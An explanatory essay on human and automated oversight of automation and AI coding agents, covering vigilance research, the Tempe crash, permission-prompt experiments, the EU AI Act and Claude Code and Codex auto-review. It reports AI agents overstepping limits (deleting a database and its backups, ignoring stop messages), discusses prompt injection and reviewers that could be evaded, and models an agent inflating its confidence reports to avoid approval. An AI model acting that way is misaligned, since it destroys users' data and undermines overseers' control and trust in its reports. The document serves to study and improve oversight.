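| Car under UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 s before the car starts to stop, except after a severe failure | About 3 s to act on average, then 15 to 25 s to drive normally |
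| Five search robots calling at once | 30 s each, in the example above | 15 s for the first robot, 75 s for the last |
| Insulin pump nearing the end of automatic mode | Up to 90 min at a fixed insulin rate | A few minutes if awake, possibly hours if asleep |
| Nuclear plant accident | Depends on the fault; automatic systems cover roughly the first 30 min | Designers allow 30 min in the control room and an hour elsewhere |
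| Coding agent that stops for permission | Unlimited | As long as it takes to read and understand the command |
| Coding agent deleting a database and its backups | 9 s or less | Probably 15 s or more, if anyone is watching |
| Coding agent deleting a database that has a separate backup | Until the backup expires | Minutes to days, depending on when someone notices |

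## How monitoring and repeated approval affect attention

Users can take as long as they need to read a permission prompt, but they may still approve a dangerous command after a glance. People watching a display where little happens become less attentive over time, which psychologists call a decline in *vigilance*. *Complacency* is checking a machine too little because it has rarely failed. Even an attentive operator may intervene badly if they are out of practice after letting the machine do the work for a long time.

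### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described all of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The monitoring therefore has to be done by an alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

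One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down instrument readings. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a click on "approve" doesn't show that somebody has read the command.

Someone who has monitored a process for years may have become a novice at running it by hand. They also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of the time benefited from operators who had learned the work manually, and that later operators would lack this experience. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

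Later experiments measured how people cope when automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one. The average correlation with performance was 0.51 while the automation worked, but −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the job by hand. People also tended to be less aware of the situation when more of the work was automated (−0.29). The researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall farther. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

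The effect looked strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that made this comparison, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although that figure seems to come from only two experiments. People who still choose the action themselves may stay more aware of the situation.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because the degree of automation had no effect in it. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies found drivers looked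 away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself, but that the evidence as a whole was inconsistent.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel, ready to take over. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US safety board's report on the crash, describes how she failed to do this.

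A television show was streaming on the operator's phone, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. She looked up 1 second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

An attentive operator would probably have had enough time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian already crossing ahead, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it. The NTSB estimated that an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, allowing for uncertainty about when they would have noticed her. The test drivers in Liang and colleagues' figures took 1.14 seconds on average, though 2 to 4 seconds would be tight for somebody absorbed in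 another task.

The show was already playing when the trip began, so a decline in the operator's vigilance during the trip is unlikely to be the main explanation. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. She looked away from the road even though she had completed three weeks of training and knew Uber's rule against using a phone at the wheel, for which the penalty was dismissal.

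Uber could have noticed the problem from the cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, the company had also gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

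The car's software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier movements. The operator's tablet showed no alert in the moments before the crash. A loud warning at the first detection would have left 3.5 seconds to start braking, but if the car had sounded one for every object it had trouble classifying, the operator might soon have learned to ignore the warnings.

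The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because of possible radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

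### A dangerous command among safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on people's attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

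The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the second model that checks commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, so the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
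| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the testers or the reviewer were enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the testers would therefore have raised the reviewer's catch rate by only about half a percentage point. The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the reviewer allowed. They caught six of these, whereas a refusal rate of 13.6% would have caught about 16. Perhaps those commands looked less dangerous to both.

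A prompt always appears in time to stop the harm, so the testers' chance of preventing it on their own was their refusal rate, 13.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start.

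Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Early in a session, about 17% of testers who saw a dangerous command refused it. Showing people fewer prompts might bring the refusal rate back up to that level, but something else would have to raise it further.

One likely reason for the low rate is that the code did not belong to the testers, and a deleted file in a test environment would not have lost them a day's work. A programmer protecting a live customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have encouraged care. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas one that deletes a real database may look much more routine.

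Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. Its account of the experiment omits how many safe commands the testers and the reviewer refused, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of the exact rate at which real users catch dangerous commands. Still, people with something at stake would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the reviewer.

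### Prompts, plans and interruptions

Real users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts. By itself, this does not show that they are careless, since most commands are probably safe. Suppose that one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and that reading each one properly takes 10 seconds. A user who read them all would spend over five and a half hours for each dangerous command. That time would be well spent if the command would have deleted a month's work, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. Either way, the user would gain nothing from reading the other 2,000 or so commands, which were harmless.

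Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code submits for approval. Plans come up less often than command prompts, are usually easier to read, and concern something the user has an opinion about. The rejection rate suggests that people engage more when a request involves a decision they care about. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because many of the rejections may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

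Approving an agent's plan cannot replace checking its commands, because the agent may do something the plan did not mention. At PocketOS, for instance, a user could have approved a sensible plan for the original task without learning that the agent would later delete the company's database.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows every command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. About 62% of users had at some point either used the bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Asking about every action can therefore result in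 users seeing almost no prompts. Similarly, some people with insulin pumps stopped using automatic mode because it required too much of them.

Experienced users use automatic approval more, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic reported both trends in February 2026 and acknowledges that a shift towards watching for trouble may not fully explain them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing a default they never liked. People who keep using the agent for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

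Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%). Experienced users' higher interruption rate therefore does not measure how many dangerous actions they would catch.

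People also appear to be less involved when the work is more complex. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. An AI model classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. The agent partly compensated by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

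### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent run, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They focused on setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the finished code. They also gave the agents fairly small tasks, which made it less risky not to monitor them. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and people who now leave agents running for hours can miss more if they don't monitor them.

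Reviewing the finished code was also difficult, because agents produced a lot of it and the developers found it harder to understand than code they had written themselves. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. When the agent corrected a mistake, the developer had to review the code again in case the agent had altered something else.

The developers therefore took shortcuts. Some treated a good plan as evidence of good code, or relied on the code passing its tests. Others skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. These checks save time and often work, but an agent can write a sensible plan and not follow it, and tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. One developer, however, read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would expect an explanation of exactly how the code behaved.

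Bainbridge described supervisors who lose their skills through lack of practice, but some of these developers were supervising work they had never learned to do. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, while admitting to being no judge of Go. The developer had the time to review the code and made the effort, but didn't know enough Go for the review to be worth much.

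Better displays can speed up checking without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants could watch the agent, edit its plan and take over the browser, but many still ended up with wrong results. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes were wrong. On a simpler task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two.

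The team then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface (0.85). With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, but they suggest that a display shouldn't be judged by how confident its users feel. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, but this doesn't show that it carried out each step correctly.

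### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

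- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list, so the experiments with developers are relevant to Article 14 only by analogy.

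The analogy is discouraging. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were probably better placed than most people to understand their systems, yet some could not tell how an agent reached its decisions, and they trusted it most in the areas they knew least about. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty to clash with developers' time-saving shortcuts. A stop button works only if someone notices when to press it, and awareness of over-reliance may not help much. Uber's operator knew that her job was to watch the road, and Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

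The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second person helps, but less than one might hope if each is inattentive. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of errors independently would together catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

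Ben Green had made a broader objection before the Act became law, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that such policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable and shifting the blame to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before putting the decision to public review. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue that AI agents need more than a human in the loop, and direct their recommendations at the organisations that build and deploy these agents.

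The Tempe crash supports Green's concern about blame. Uber's software could not predict the path of a pedestrian it had failed to classify, and Uber chose to rely on a single operator whom it rarely checked. Yet official investigators named the operator's failure to pay attention as the probable cause.

There is still a good case for Article 14. Without a rule like it, a company could sell a hiring system whose decisions nobody at the employer could understand, override or stop. A person may also have information the system lacks, such as why an applicant has a two-year gap in their work history. And the article puts its main duty on the company that designs the system, so a regulator could ask why Uber's tablet gave no warning as well as why the operator was looking at her phone.

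Article 14 also does not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues against rules that would, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and says people should instead be in a position to intervene when it matters. The article's wording allows that kind of oversight, but it also allows a company to appoint a trained overseer with a stop button and never check whether they notice problems.

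A company that uses AI to screen job applicants could test its overseer's attention by adding some plainly wrong rejections to the review queue and recording how many the overseer reverses, both at the start of the day and after the fiftieth case. If the overseer reversed only 5% of them, the company would know that it needed another safeguard.

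## Safeguards for failures faster than human reaction

The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds or less, so even an attentive employee would probably have been too late to stop it. When a failure happens that fast, something other than a person has to stop it, limit the damage or make the damage reversible.

### Stopping without help

A *safe state* is a condition that a machine can reach by itself and stay in without causing harm. For a car or a search robot, this usually means standing still. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a machine can lose its safe state before anything has visibly gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. To be safe, it needs enough room to stop:

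v² / (2a) < d

where v is its speed, a is how hard it can brake and d is the distance to the wall.

A search robot that rolls at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 25 centimetres to stop. In the earlier stairwell example, it could call the driver 5 metres from the edge, wait nine seconds, and start braking with half a metre left. If the driver responded too slowly, the team would lose some time, but the robot would stop before the edge. This works only if the robot's sensors detect the stairwell. When they can't detect hazards far ahead, the robot can slow down, since halving its speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter.

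Stopping isn't always safe or possible. Another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a motorway lane, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, although it can circle well away from the ground. The insulin pump's fixed background rate is safe only temporarily.

A coding agent can stop between commands, but a half-finished change may leave the program broken. Databases deal with this by grouping changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all.

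The stop control also shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw had no effect because the agent itself had to act on them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with a companion report on managing AI agents, recommends shutdown controls that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot alter (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It also recommends intermediate steps, such as slowing an agent down or cutting off its access to sensitive resources, so that the operator doesn't have to choose between ignoring a problem and ending the whole job.

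### Taking control from a pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An instructor flying nearby radioed three times and the cockpit sounded warnings, but the student was unconscious. At about the time of the third call, software rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

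The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to pull up now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the software takes control. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The designers of software that automatically pulls an aircraft out of a dive had to decide how late it should act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From these flights, the researchers decided that the software should act no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still succeed. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the software shouldn't get in the way. This leaves no time to ask the pilot for permission, since drivers in simulators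 take an average of 2.7 seconds just to touch the controls.

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it then prevents none. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The system therefore doesn't act during landing or refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery and choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

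Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust in the system. The researchers also warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, which would offset some of the safety it provides.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. These counts leave out unnecessary pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service. Still,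 the system can save an unconscious pilot, which no cockpit warning can do. The US Navy is adopting it too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

A newer design takes control gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a modified F-16 of software that keeps the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and location by mixing the pilot's command with a recovery command. When the aircraft is far from a limit, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the recovery command gets more weight, and it can replace the pilot's command entirely if necessary. Over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. Fourteen successes are too few to establish high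 reliability, because even if the trials were independent, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 20%.

### Limits set beforehand

Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment to act because the ground stays where it is and engineers can calculate how an aircraft will move. Nobody has a similar calculation for whether a shell command will ruin a business. A preset limit reduces the possible loss, so it works even if the estimated chance of failure is wrong.

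An agent with a spending cap of $100 a day can waste at most $300 over a three-day weekend, even if its display shows high confidence throughout. The cap has to apply to the day's total, because an agent limited to $100 per purchase could still spend $5,000 by making 50 purchases.

Stock exchanges use trading halts in a similar way. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes. Nobody needs to know why prices are falling for the halt to begin, and it gives people time to find out before automated traders can resume selling.

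For coding agents, the usual limit is a *sandbox*, which restricts the files and networks the agent can reach. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, change those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. Blocking network access would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent had to send its request to another company's computers. An access token that worked only in the test environment would also have prevented it.

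But agents often have good reasons to cross these limits, for instance to download a software package. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that giving an agent network access breaks its isolation. Users who tire of the configuration may remove the limits altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizeable minority of their OpenAI colleagues let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One had written a rule that always allowed the agent to start a copy of itself with no restrictions.

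### Delay and reversal

Delaying an action gives people that much more time to stop it. If a hosting company keeps deleted storage for 48 hours before erasing it, the customer has two days to notice a mistake instead of nine seconds.

An agent can also make a large change in stages. For example, an agent updating prices on 10,000 products could update 100 of them, then wait an hour while someone checks them. If every new price is wrong, the mistake affects only 1% of the products. But if the agent gets one price in 1,000 wrong, the first 100 have only about a 10% chance of including a mistake. Staged changes therefore protect better against common faults than against rare ones.

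When a mistake gets through, the user needs a way to undo it. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without review, partly because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a user can reverse them together. This would help with the half-renamed function in the earlier example, where undoing only the last edit would leave the program broken. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may also need those notes restored to an earlier version, in case they lead it to repeat the mistake.

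Backups must be stored where the agent cannot delete them, as PocketOS learned when an agent deleted its backups. Backups don't help with leaks. If an agent posts a password on a public website, deleting the post doesn't remove the copies other people have made, so actions like this have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### What Claude Code's reviewer checks

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model does this checking. Ordinary file reads and edits within the project don't need its review, but it checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

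The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into approving an action. Leaving out the tool output protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. A separate program scans the tool output and warns the agent if it appears to contain an attack.

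The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block, which fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for instance by turning off logging
- using things the agent has no reason to trust, or searching for passwords and access tokens
- bypassing other people's checks or changing resources they share

The rules also cover how to interpret the user's request. For example, "Clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside, are blocked in auto mode even if the user asks for them. To carry them out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

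When an action is blocked, the agent normally continues the job after receiving the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if it is running without a screen where it can ask for approval. This works like a trading halt. A single block may be a false alarm, but repeated blocks suggest that the agent is stuck or keeps attempting something it shouldn't. The rule can't help if the reviewer approves a harmful command the first time.

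The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about the actions that the first has flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
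|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more harmful actions through. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 blocks only after about 5,000 actions, so the return to manual approval should rarely happen by chance. The 17% is less certain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

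### Attacks and real sessions

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, including attacks Anthropic had seen. On a separate set Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, 7% is not an estimate of the share of harmful actions the reviewer misses in ordinary use.

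In another test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode's reviewer, so the reviewer had little left to stop. The benefit of a reviewer was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

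Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded each one for harm the user had not explicitly requested. It found serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

This comparison was not randomised. People chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the software flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, there would be about 0.6 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 in manual mode and 0.7 in auto mode, which would reverse the ranking. These flagging rates are invented because Anthropic did not publish the real ones. The result is reassuring, since a much more dangerous auto mode would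 probably have looked worse, but it doesn't show that auto mode prevented the harm.

### Two hours of prompts

OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to go outside. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning the limits stay the same and only the approver changes.

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues gave an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

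- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

At ten seconds each, 720 prompts would take a person two hours. Three would take half a minute, or half an hour if the person spent ten minutes on each. But the person would see only requests that the reviewer had already denied, so they would miss any mistakes among the 713 approvals. The breakdown does not show how many of those approvals were mistakes.

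In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overreached, and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The denial rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when the team included other kinds, such as deleting or tampering with data, although the team considered many of the additional misses too minor to matter.

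Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and that testers misled it. It is also not meant to catch a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do the harm inside the sandbox, where there is no review.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

Both companies' reviewers are language models from the same developer as the agent, so reviewer and agent may make the same errors. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in every 1,000 tasks and the reviewer misses 10% of these. A harmful action then gets through once in 10,000 tasks. But if half of the harmful actions come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it will miss all of those and 10% of the rest, or 55% altogether, and a harmful action will get through about once in 1,800 tasks.

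Anthropic's results suggest that the agent and its reviewer make some of the same errors. The reviewer missed 17% of the agent's real overreach but only 5.7% of artificial leaks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had presumably misread the request in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer stops the agent from persuading it, but both models still have to interpret the same ambiguous request.

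Separating the two jobs has another benefit. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers train the main agent to finish tasks, which can lead it to treat a permission check as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. Developers can also test the reviewer on thousands of known cases, which they can't do with each user.

Bengio and colleagues worry that, as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. A person could also check every command, but this would probably add little, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

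A more promising role for people is to decide on plans and boundaries. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, and one decision about a boundary can cover thousands of commands. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers do this. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, lets agents work overnight but checks any comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Engineers there also block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. Anthropic selected these customers for publicity, so their accounts show that the arrangement can work but not how often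 it fails.

People can also set boundaries badly. Many users have a rule allowing any `python` command, and auto mode ignores rules that broad. People may be better at choosing boundaries than at reading hundreds of commands, but they still need safe defaults and a warning when a rule allows more than they probably intended.

### Earning autonomy

Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should use the agent's track record to decide when to relax approval requirements. The amount of oversight should also depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is.

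Setting autonomy by displayed reliability is easiest for actions that are common and reversible. If an agent has made 3,000 edits of one kind without a serious error, its error rate for those edits is probably below 0.1%, by the earlier calculation for clean runs. That may be good enough for edits that a programmer can undo, but not for deleting live databases, and no company would test 3,000 deletions on its customers' data. It could test the agent on copies, but a copy may not include the misleading file or forgotten access token that causes a failure in the live system.

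A good record also applies only to the system that produced it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent can drift from the behaviour its developers approved as it builds up memories and its surroundings change. Replacing the model is a bigger change. An agent whose record allowed it to edit files without approval should need approval again after such an update, until it has built a new record. A good record with files also does not justify giving the agent access to the backups.

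## Displays that depend on the system's own reports

An agent whose autonomy depends on its record may also produce part of that record. Devin, for instance, rates its own confidence, and when the rating is below green, it asks questions or waits for approval. Training that rewards an agent for working without interruptions also rewards it for rating its confidence high enough to avoid them.

### A bonus for reporting 90%

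An invented example shows how this could distort a display. An agent states a confidence r before each task, and its training reward is

1 − (r − Y)²

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in Hathidara's training. If the agent's true chance of success is p, reporting anything other than p lowers the average reward by (r − p)².

Now suppose the agent can skip approval whenever r reaches a threshold T, and that skipping approval earns it a bonus B, perhaps because it finishes more tasks. When p is below T, reporting T instead of p costs (T − p)² and gains B. It therefore pays to report T when

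(T − p)² < B

or, solving for p, when

p > T − √B

If T is 0.9 and B is 0.04 (so √B is 0.2), the agent earns the most by reporting 90% for every task with a true chance between 70% and 90%. On a task with an 80% chance, the accurate report earns 0.84 on average, while a report of 90% earns 0.87.

This can happen without anyone, including the agent, intending it. An agent's reports vary a little during training, and training reinforces the ones that earn more reward. Even with no bonus in the formula, developers could get the same result by testing several versions of an agent and keeping the one that interrupts users least.

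If the tasks between 70% and 90% are evenly spread, the ones the agent inflates to 90% succeed only 80% of the time, so they fail twice as often as the display indicates. Relabelling them as 80% would correct the average, but the operator still couldn't tell a 72% task from an 89% one. Ratings below 70% remain accurate, because the agent would lose more by inflating them than it would gain from the bonus, so an operator has more reason to believe a low rating than a high one.

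Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Even if the agent had to report 100% to skip approval, it would gain by reporting 100% on every task with a true chance above 80%. Counting accuracy a hundred times as heavily would narrow the range in which the agent inflates its reports to between 88% and 90%. To eliminate the inflation, the developer has to stop the bonus from depending on the report.

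### The off-switch game

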